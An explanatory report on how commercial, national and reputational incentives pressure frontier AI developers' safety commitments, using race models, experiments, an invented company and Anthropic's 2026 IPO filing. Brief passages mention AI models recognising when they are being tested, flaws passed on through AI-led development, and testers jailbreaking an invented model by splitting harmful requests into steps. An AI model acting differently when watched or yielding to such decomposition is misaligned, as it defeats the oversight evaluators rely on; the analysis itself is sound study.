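# How commercial, national and reputational incentives get in the way of trustworthy AI development

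## What does trustworthy AI development require, and what competes with it?

Trustworthy AI development means building artificial intelligence so that the risk of harm stays acceptably low and people outside the developer can verify that it does. This matters most for the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that build frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that are among the most capable in existence. These companies have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, withhold models they cannot make safe, and report what they find. Those promises can be hard to keep because the companies also need money from customers and investors, work in countries whose governments want to lead in AI, and employ researchers who want to be first.

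### Evidence instead of good intentions

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that responsible development involves testing a system's safety and security while building it, studying its likely social impact before release, and being willing to delay a release or abandon a project that doesn't meet a high standard. They counted a system as responsibly developed only if most people would accept both its risk and the amount of evidence behind the risk estimate, so a model that happens to be harmless doesn't qualify if nobody tested it properly.

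*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that outsiders judge AI developers by their verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough to be false and open to evidence and argument. The paper defines a developer as trustworthy if it routinely supplies enough evidence for what it claims. Its examples range from a promise to follow the company's own stated rules on using data to a promise to act in line with society's interests. An auditor could check the promise about data against the company's records, but it is hard to think of a record that would refute the promise about society.

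"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) points out that passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that support aircraft safety, not because of the company's publicity about it. In 2020, AI had more publicity than institutions. Over 80 organisations had published ethics principles, but these were non-binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed its own. This led to accusations of ethics washing, which means using the language or institutions of responsibility for appearance without changing conduct.

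A company that says it means well may be right, but nobody can inspect its motives. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) observes that people trust a machine if it is competent and reliable, but to trust a person or an institution they also have to judge motives and integrity. The paper's proposals mostly leave motives aside and concentrate on conduct: developers should follow good practice, and outsiders should be able to see them do it.

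This notion of trustworthiness is deliberately narrow. A company could meet it while taking a reckless risk, if it documented the decision with complete candour. Brundage and colleagues said that checking claims would not be enough, because some important claims are hard to check and because governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

Nearly six years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) found that most outside assessments of frontier AI still relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers that gave assessors non-public access could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. At best, current practice reaches the lowest level, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest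 level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### The promises and the people who should enforce them

A safety commitment is a developer's public or contractual promise to do something for safety. The broadest set is the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies from several countries signed in May 2024. The commitments are voluntary. Each company promises to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" to the work, but decides for itself who does what. The right-hand column below therefore shows a typical division of labour, not one the signatories agreed on.

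| Commitment | What the company promises | Who inside should enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | To assess severe risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training | A review team that runs the tests and can advise against release |
| Withhold | To set risk thresholds in advance, and not to develop or deploy a model that it cannot keep below them | Whoever takes the release decision, with a safety committee advising and the board above |
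| Secure | To protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model | Security staff, with a safety committee that can stop work until protections are in place |
| Disclose | To report what a model can do, where it fails and how the company is keeping its promises | The review team, plus a reporting channel for staff who think the public account is wrong |
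| Fund research | To give priority to research on the risks that frontier AI poses to society | Executives and the board, through the budget |

Signatories also agreed to publish a frontier safety policy, a developer's written rules on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared the twelve policies that existed in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve included safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability, and eleven included protection of model weights. Eight set conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment, which leaves three companies that set no condition under which they would keep a model from the public.

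The bodies in the table's last column, together with their procedures, make up a company's internal governance. In the release decision, someone with authority decides whether a model may go into use, inside or outside the company. It matters who decides. According to the survey of company policies by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the chipmaker NVIDIA, which also builds models, requires a business unit's leader to approve a model with the second-highest of five risk scores. An independent committee decides only when a model has the highest score. A unit's leader may judge risk carefully but presumably also has a revenue target.

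Some companies add a trust, a body meant to guard the company's purpose, often by choosing directors. A company can also become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Brundage and colleagues saw benefit corporations as one way to bring a company's financial incentives closer to the public interest. They also considered ordinary employees important. Staff can catch unsafe practices only if they know what the company is building, feel able to object, and have managers who listen.

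There is limited evidence on whether these measures work. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether developers comply with their own policies, and no established way to validate a developer's pre-release judgment that a risk is acceptable.

### Three incentives

An incentive is a reward or penalty that gives someone a reason to choose one option over another. Commercial, national and reputational incentives all affect safety commitments, and they act on different people.

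Executives, investors and staff who own shares feel the company's need for revenue and capital, and they gain from early release, fast growth and a forecast that holds up until the next fundraising round. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

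National advantage is a lead over other countries in wealth or military strength. It matters first to governments, and through them to their suppliers. Governments increasingly treat AI as strategic, and a country may hesitate to impose safety measures that slow its own developers if it thinks other countries are not imposing similar ones. Brundage and colleagues heard the same reasoning from several great powers about autonomous weapons: "if we don't develop them, others will".

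Researchers and laboratories also want to be first and well regarded, which brings them credit for discoveries, top places in rankings and their pick of new recruits. This concern for reputation gives a developer a reason to keep quiet about its own failures, particularly if it cannot trust rivals to be open about theirs.

Commercial, national and reputational incentives can also favour caution. Unsafe products lose customers and bring lawsuits and regulation, no government wants a dangerous model used to attack its own hospitals, and a laboratory can earn a good reputation by being careful. Askell and colleagues assumed, as a worst case for analysis, that companies care only about profit. They did not believe this, because people with consciences run and work in companies, and they warned that the assumption can become self-fulfilling.

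### A week at an invented company

Calder, an imaginary developer, plans to release an imaginary model, Wren, next Monday.

This Monday the review team reports that Wren can carry out parts of a cyberattack that the previous model could not. Testers got past its safeguards in 6 of 40 attempts by breaking a harmful request into small steps. Calder's frontier safety policy forbids release at this level of ability until the safeguards are "robust", a word that nobody at Calder defined. The team asks for a month to repair the safeguards and test again.

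On Tuesday the request reaches the finance director, who is halfway through a funding round. She has shown investors a forecast that assumes Wren launches next week, and two large customers' contracts specify that date. Staff will be able to sell shares after the round, so most people in the meeting, including the testers, stand to gain if Wren launches on time. Nobody proposes to ship a dangerous model, but someone asks whether the team could retest only the cyber safeguards, in ten days. Brundage and colleagues describe real safety teams facing similar internal pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

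On Wednesday an official at the defence ministry calls to ask for Wren for a trial on protecting government networks. He mentions that a foreign laboratory has a similar model nearly ready and that the ministry would prefer to buy at home, though he doesn't ask Calder to skip anything. By the afternoon people at Calder are saying that the delay helps a less careful country. The ministry also has a reason to want the extra month, since an attacker could use Wren against those same networks, but the official who called needs the model for his trial.

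By Thursday, reputation has also become a concern. Wren's lead researcher can't publish his paper until the model is released, and he has heard that a rival group is about to publish something similar. The communications staff are drafting the public report, which describes 6 failures in 40 as "strong resistance to most attacks". The head of the review team also has her reputation to consider, because she delayed the last launch over a problem that turned out to be small.

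On Friday the safety committee recommends the full month. The chief executive, who makes the release decision, settles on ten days, a retest of the cyber safeguards and a limit on new accounts. The board gets a one-page summary.

Some made-up figures show how reasonable people could end up there. Suppose that launching on time carries a 1 in 100 chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage, mostly to people who never bought anything from Calder, and that a month's work would remove the risk. The expected damage is $100 million. If lawsuits and lost business would make Calder bear a tenth of it, Calder's own expected loss is $10 million. Waiting would cost Calder $5 million in postponed sales and $40 million in business lost to a rival that launches on time. The month's work would therefore cost Calder $45 million and save it $10 million. The other $90 million of expected damage is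 an externality, a cost of an action that falls on people who had no part in deciding it. Askell and colleagues give the everyday example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who chose it.

The rival faces the same choice with the same figures. If both companies wait, each loses $5 million but no customers. If both launch on time, each has expected losses of $10 million, so both would be better off if both waited. But if the rival waits, Calder can launch and take customers worth $40 million from it, and if the rival launches, Calder has to launch to keep its own. Either way, launching leaves Calder $35 million better off than waiting, and the same is true for the rival. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does best by an action that leaves all of them worse off when all take it. In a race, where being first carries a large extra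 reward, companies have reason to accept still more risk to move faster.

Calder may not have broken its promise. Ten days may have been enough, and the testers may have asked for a month out of habit. An incentive puts pressure on a decision, but it doesn't by itself show what a company did or why, since a company can wait despite heavy pressure or be careless under very little. To find out, someone would have to see what the review team asked for on Monday, learn who cut the retest to ten days, and read the page that went to the board. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have governance records and staff interviews of this sort, but Calder's customers will have only the published report, which describes "strong resistance to most attacks".

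## Why would a developer that values safety still cut corners?

Calder's shorter retest made financial sense because a rival was ready to take its customers and because outsiders would bear most of the damage from an attack. Either fact is enough to weaken safety work, even at a company that takes the danger seriously.

### A race in which everyone fears disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure created by rivals alone. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

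A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team values that at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much it minds a rival's safe success. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Without rivals, any of these teams would choose complete safety, because it would gain nothing from choosing less.

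Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has to make up for its lower capability, so it can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, which is the chance that its own AI works. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what a rival's success is worth. The runner-up stays behind only if

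s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants s to be as high as possible, since s is its own chance of success. It therefore chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. If the leader tried to be completely safe, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.8. That would be worth nearly 0.8 to the runner-up, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win. The leader would have to respond by taking slightly less care, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader reached 0.4. The runner-up would then need to drop below 0.2 to win, which would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2).

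With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader could be completely safe.

People at Calder argued that a delay would help a less careful country. In this version of the model, that argument holds for the leader but not for the runner-up, which is less capable and so can only overtake the leader by being less careful.

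### More teams, more enmity and more information

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, skill decides the race. As µ shrinks, a team can win by skipping precautions, and when µ is close to 0, the teams end up taking none.

They then compared three states of knowledge. The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when µ = 2.

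| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the danger because a team that hates to see a rival win will accept more risk to prevent it. Adding teams also raises the danger. When all capabilities are public, more teams usually means a closer runner-up, and the average lead with five teams is half what it is with two. When no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each of n teams has a 1 in n chance of winning, so adding teams makes each one more likely to lose. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, so a team that will probably lose gives up little by being careless.

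More surprisingly, teams may take more risks when they know more about capabilities. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether it is weak, so it chooses a level of safety suited to the average case. Once it learns that it is weak, it has a reason to take more risks. If all the capabilities are public, even a strong team has to take risks when another is nearly as capable.

However, adding teams makes the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

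The information result covers only information about capability, so it is not a general argument against openness between developers. The model has no version in which teams can see each other's precautions and promise to match them. A developer may hurry if it learns that a rival has a better AI system, but it could slow down if it had proof that the rival was still testing. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

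### People and language models in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, watched people play a related game. They analysed the choices of 338 online participants, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 1 in 5 chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, or half of that in a tie. Each round also paid a smaller amount:

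| Player's choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Choosing Unsafe earns a player more in every round, whatever the rival does. But at the end of the game, the winner, or each player in a tie, may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups.

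In a race that happens to last nine rounds, with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe would have 68 each, but each keeps the points only 40% of the time, for an average of 27. Both are therefore better off if both are careful. However, a player whose rival always chooses Safe can choose Unsafe once, take the whole prize, and expect about 103 points. At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe average 61 points each, so the conflict between individual and shared interests disappears.

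The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found almost no difference. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

The researchers reached the finding in the paper's title through exploratory analysis, after those predictions failed. The clearest pattern was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that they would choose Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just played Unsafe as if their rival had played Safe.

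The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe. This result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded the player's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction. A simpler explanation than fear is that players who expect to lose can collect the higher payments for Unsafe without risking a setback, because only winners and tied players can suffer one.

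Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more careful people would have been without one. The researchers also caution that the results are associations, because earlier moves affect both a player's position and the player's next move. The response to a rival's last move is the more believable result, partly because people respond similarly in other repeated games.

A companion study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), had language models play the same race with the same table of payments. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. People averaged 56%, but individuals varied widely, while most of the language models each kept to a narrow range. Changing the executive described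 in the instructions from very cautious to very fond of risk raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, so the rate didn't rise steadily with the number of rivals. But this isn't a clean test of the 2013 model, because the payments also changed with the number of players.

We don't know how well language models understand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payments only 17% of the time. A Safe move by a language model is therefore poor evidence that it weighed the danger, and even weaker evidence of what a company would do.

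### One prize, slower work and a ruined winner

In both the model and the experiments, whoever is ahead at the end wins a large prize. Askell and colleagues doubted that AI development has a finish line and thought it might instead be a perpetual race between companies to stay ahead. Such a race still rewards speed if the companies are close together.

They also questioned whether being first is worth so much. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for regulation to settle. Some research on other industries suggests that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If that is true of AI, a developer has little reason to take risks to move faster. Calder feared losing $40 million to its rival, but a real developer's loss depends on its revenue and what it has promised investors.

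The 2013 model also assumes that a team loses exactly one unit of capability for each unit of safety it adds. Askell and colleagues needed only a weaker assumption, that money spent on safety speeds up development less than the same money spent elsewhere. This is probably true of a month spent attacking a finished AI system to find its weaknesses. It is less obviously true of work that makes a system reliable, because customers pay for reliability. The 2013 model allows for this, because µ is large and the danger is small when differences in skill are large compared with the time that precautions take.

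The assumption that fits real companies worst is that a racer bears the harm from its own disaster. In the 2013 model a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, and in the experiments only the winner suffers. Real companies can't lose more than they own, and Askell and colleagues point out that this limit may lead companies to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. The theory therefore probably understates the temptation to cut corners, because its racers have more to fear from their own accidents than a real developer does.

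In another respect, the 2013 model may overstate the danger. A disaster in it hurts the losers as much as the winner, which is reasonable for a catastrophe. But after an ordinary product failure, a rival may gain customers. A company that expects the leader to have such a failure has less reason to take risks to overtake it.

Finally, the teams in the model know exactly how safe they are, but Askell and colleagues note that a real company may spend too little on safety without meaning to, because it is overconfident or doesn't foresee the effects of a small cut.

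### When other people pay for the damage

A developer can have reason to neglect safety even if it has no rivals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains this as a market failure, in which choices that suit each buyer and seller leave society worse off. If harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace, a company gets little in return for preventing it. For example, the person shown in a nonconsensual AI-generated sexual image bears the harm, but the developer's customer is whoever made the image. Calder's $90 million externality was the same kind of cost.

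The law can make companies pay for some of this damage. But it may be hard to trace an injury caused by AI to a particular design choice, especially when the developer's records of how it managed the risk aren't public. Responsibility may also be divided among the developer, the company that built an application on the model, the business that deployed it and the person who used it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is still uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with these problems.

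Even the risk of harming its own customers may give a company little reason to invest in safety. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, which passengers can't inspect. If buyers can't tell which product is safer, they won't pay more for it, so a careful developer can't recover its extra costs through higher prices.

Most of the support for this account comes from economic theory and other industries. Direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The report also raised the possibility that a dangerous release would damage trust in a company so badly that caution would be better for business in the long term.

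*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. They gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with AI that has dangerous capabilities and with AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks.

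On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics will cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if organisations carry on as they are. With practical, cost-effective precautions, their average estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk.

These figures measure what experts believe, and some of those experts have presumably read the theory that their answers seem to support. The severity ratings also came only from people with expertise in the risk they were rating. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to pick their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most common choices.

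### When competition makes firms spend more

Competition can also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to its language model to several competing firms. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would lose the agency money or damage its reputation. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. The agencies then negotiate their fees, add their own safety training and compete for customers.

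In this model, competition usually leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from the others. Since some of that gain is another agency's loss, the agencies would make more money together if they all spent less. This collective action problem can benefit the public, much like the price wars that Askell and colleagues mention, in which companies lose money and customers pay less.

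The provider, by contrast, doesn't pay for accidents in the main version of the model. It benefits from safety only because the agencies will pay higher fees for a safer product. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $6 million and save five agencies $2 million each. The training is worth doing because it would save $10 million in total. But if the provider can negotiate only half of that saving in higher fees, it gets back $5 million and doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider a little more, but each negotiates separately.

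More competition among agencies doesn't always improve safety, because it also reduces their profits and therefore the return on safety. As the number of agencies grows, safety can fall at first and rise only once there are enough customers to make the provider's own spending on it worthwhile.

Tsoy also examined minimum safety standards. A standard for the finished product makes no difference if the agencies would have met it anyway. A standard above that level makes the product safer and never causes the provider to spend less. If a regulator sets the standard for the provider's model, the agencies may cut back their own training, but not by enough to make the product less safe. A very strict standard can reduce profits so much that agencies stop using the model or the provider leaves the market. These results assume perfect enforcement. Weak regulation doesn't backfire in Tsoy's analysis,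 but it could in an earlier one by Laufer and colleagues, which had one provider and one firm.

Tsoy's model covers smaller errors that become rarer with more training data, not catastrophic risk. Its main version has a single provider, so developers don't race each other and safety training doesn't delay a release. The model is therefore compatible with the 2013 race model. A travel agency has good reason to pay for a chatbot that doesn't mislead its customers, but much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same language model to attack a hospital. If real customers think the same way, they will reward developers for reliability, but developers will have to fund protection against the gravest dangers themselves.

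### When can rivals afford to be careful?

Launching left Calder $35 million better off whatever its rival did, so complete trust in the rival wouldn't have changed the decision. Askell and colleagues worked out what could. In their account, a company compares the value of waiting with the value of launching, using its estimate p of the chance that the other company will wait. Waiting is the better choice if

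p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Here a is what the company gets if both wait, b if it waits alone, c if it launches alone, and d if both launch. These payoffs give five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and the table lists each with an example.

| Condition | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Raises p | The rival can show that it is running its tests |
| Shared upside | Raises a | Customers pay more for products from a careful industry |
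| Low exposure | Raises b | Customers stay with a company that delays for safety |
| Low advantage | Lowers c | A regulator fines a company that skips its tests |
| Shared downside | Lowers d | Courts make both companies pay for the damage they cause |

Calder loses $5 million if both companies wait to finish their tests, loses $45 million if it waits alone, gains $30 million if only its rival waits, and loses $10 million if neither does. Waiting is therefore the worse choice for Calder, however likely its rival is to wait. If a group of banks and hospitals offered each company contracts worth $50 million on condition that both finish their tests, Calder would instead gain $45 million if both waited. It should then wait if it thinks its rival is more than 70% likely to do the same.

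Suppose also that customers become less willing to switch, so a company that launches alone takes only $20 million of business from the other. This changes b to −25 and c to 10, and Calder now needs to be only 30% confident. Trust starts to matter once the other conditions make cooperation possible.

Real companies also deal with each other more than once. A company that expects to meet its rival again can reward good conduct and retaliate against bad, which makes cooperation easier. Trust can grow this way, but it could also collapse if companies act like the participants who answered a rival's Unsafe move with one of their own. Askell and colleagues suggest that some willingness to forgive can stop a single mistake from ending cooperation. Companies also need a clear definition of a breach, or each may sincerely believe that the other has cheated.

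This kind of cooperation needn't stop companies from competing on price or quality. Drug companies compete hard to reach the market first, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. According to Askell and colleagues, the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

Industries can also set their own rules, with mixed results. In the United States, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects nuclear plants for the industry, and observers generally rate it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because the institute, unlike Responsible Care, has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor its work and impose real penalties.

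## How do revenue, investors and spending commitments press on safety?

A month's delay would have cost Calder $45 million, much of it because Calder couldn't cut its spending when its sales fell. Most businesses can, but frontier developers mostly can't, because they commit to buying computing capacity long before they know how much they will sell.

### Paying for computers before the model is ready

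Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train models and run them for customers. They order this computing capacity well in advance, and suppliers want guaranteed payments in return. Customers mostly pay for what they use, so if a model launches late or with restrictions, the developer earns less but still owes the same amount for computing.

Suppose Calder owes $100 million for computing in the month of Wren's launch and expects $120 million in sales. If it launches on time, it has $20 million left. If a delay costs it $45 million in sales, it takes in only $75 million and is $25 million short. If its computing bill were instead proportional to its sales, the bill after the delay would be $62.5 million and Calder would have $12.5 million left. Waiting would then cost it $7.5 million instead of $45 million. That is less than the $10 million Calder expected to lose from an attack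 if it launched on time, so waiting would be the better business decision.

This pressure is weaker when computing capacity is scarce, because a developer that delays a release can use the machines for research or for customers of its older models. Anthropic told investors that demand exceeded its capacity, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving customers accounted for less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026, and training and research accounted for most of the rest. A late release would therefore leave few of its machines idle, but it would postpone the income that is supposed to pay for them.

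### What Anthropic earns and owes

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. An S-1 contains the prospectus that a company must give investors before it sells shares to the American public.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). About 90% of that loss, $72.4 billion, came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value with the shares, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no money. The operating results in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) imply an operating loss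 of only about $0.7 billion for those six months.

The computing commitments are real debts by comparison, but press counts of them vary widely. Reuters counted $518 billion in a confidential draft in September, and MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion in October, when the public filing still left the total blank. Anthropic filled in the figure on 2 November. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that the company had committed to $895.4 billion and might pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed amount. Nearly all of the $895.4 billion is for computing and infrastructure.

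The table shows how much freedom Anthropic has under four of its agreements. The amounts for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the minimums in the public filing, as listed in Hindustan Times's *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The xAI figure and most of the cancellation terms come from the September draft, as described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

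| Supplier | Commitment | If Anthropic needs less capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion by 2033 | It pays Google the shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by 2036 | It pays Amazon the shortfall |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | It still pays, unless Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion by 2029 | It can cancel most of the agreement with 90 days' notice |

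A developer can reduce the cost of a delay by buying capacity for shorter periods, but it then pays more for that capacity even in months without a delay. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, at a much higher price than under its long contracts, and that this was a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million.

Some of Anthropic's funding also rewards growth, though not the release of any particular model. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in instalments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity, according to Mint's *Explained*.

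Anthropic could easily afford to delay a model for a month or a quarter. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion of the company's spending commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, when Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. It has since raised roughly $100 billion more by selling shares.

A slowdown lasting years would be much harder to afford. Anthropic must pay $447.5 billion of the total by the end of 2030, and its bills after the first twelve months average about $116 billion a year. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. The company has to keep growing quickly to pay the later bills out of sales. Otherwise it could run short of cash and default on its financing agreements, a risk in the prospectus that NDTV Profit highlighted in *Anthropic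 S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

The commitments therefore put more pressure on the company's general pace than on any single release decision. That pressure may be harder for a safety team to resist, because if the company schedules its next models too tightly, there is little time to raise a warning about a particular model and nobody has to overrule one.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

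Anthropic devoted 93 pages of the filing to risks. Companies often disclose long lists of risks before selling shares, partly because a warning helps protect them if investors later sue. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes any one risk, but some of the details are informative.

Anthropic said it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. According to NDTV Profit, it couldn't guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. In the September draft, it also warned that models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits what the tests can show. Investors therefore know that Anthropic may hold back or restrict a model, and that it may release one it should have held back.

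The same draft said that new models drive customers' use of the service and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier, as Wang and Soni reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said that its returns were unclear and that it competes with computing power and salaries for limited funds. The draft didn't disclose how much the company spends on safety. Anthropic had said separately that in a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research.

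The greatest tension concerns AI that helps to build its own successors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, describes this as the core of Anthropic's business plan. In thezvi's paraphrase, which may be blunter than the original, the company claimed that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. But Anthropic also told investors that AI-led development could produce new models too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and that a model could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

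Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down. Ten days later, Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5. According to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, in Dagens PS, the company explained that its call mainly concerned future models able to automate AI research completely, for which today's safeguards wouldn't be enough. That position is consistent, but it means Anthropic most wants to slow the development of an ability that, if thezvi is right, it has told investors it needs to compete.

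According to thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees) whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Askell and colleagues' account of cooperation would predict this, since slowing down alone is usually the worst outcome for a company.

### Selling shares to the public

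Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a stock market debut. When trading closed that day, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares that staff and others could still claim, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

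A private sale of shares brought in another $26 billion. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, as Khaleej Times reported in *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). All of them make AI hardware or rent out computing power. They therefore have reason to want Anthropic to grow, which would raise both the value of their shares in it and the demand for what they sell.

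The new money could make caution easier, because a company with plenty of cash doesn't need next month's sales to pay its staff. When trading opened, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe and will remain under human control. Anyone who bought shares after that had been warned of possible delays.

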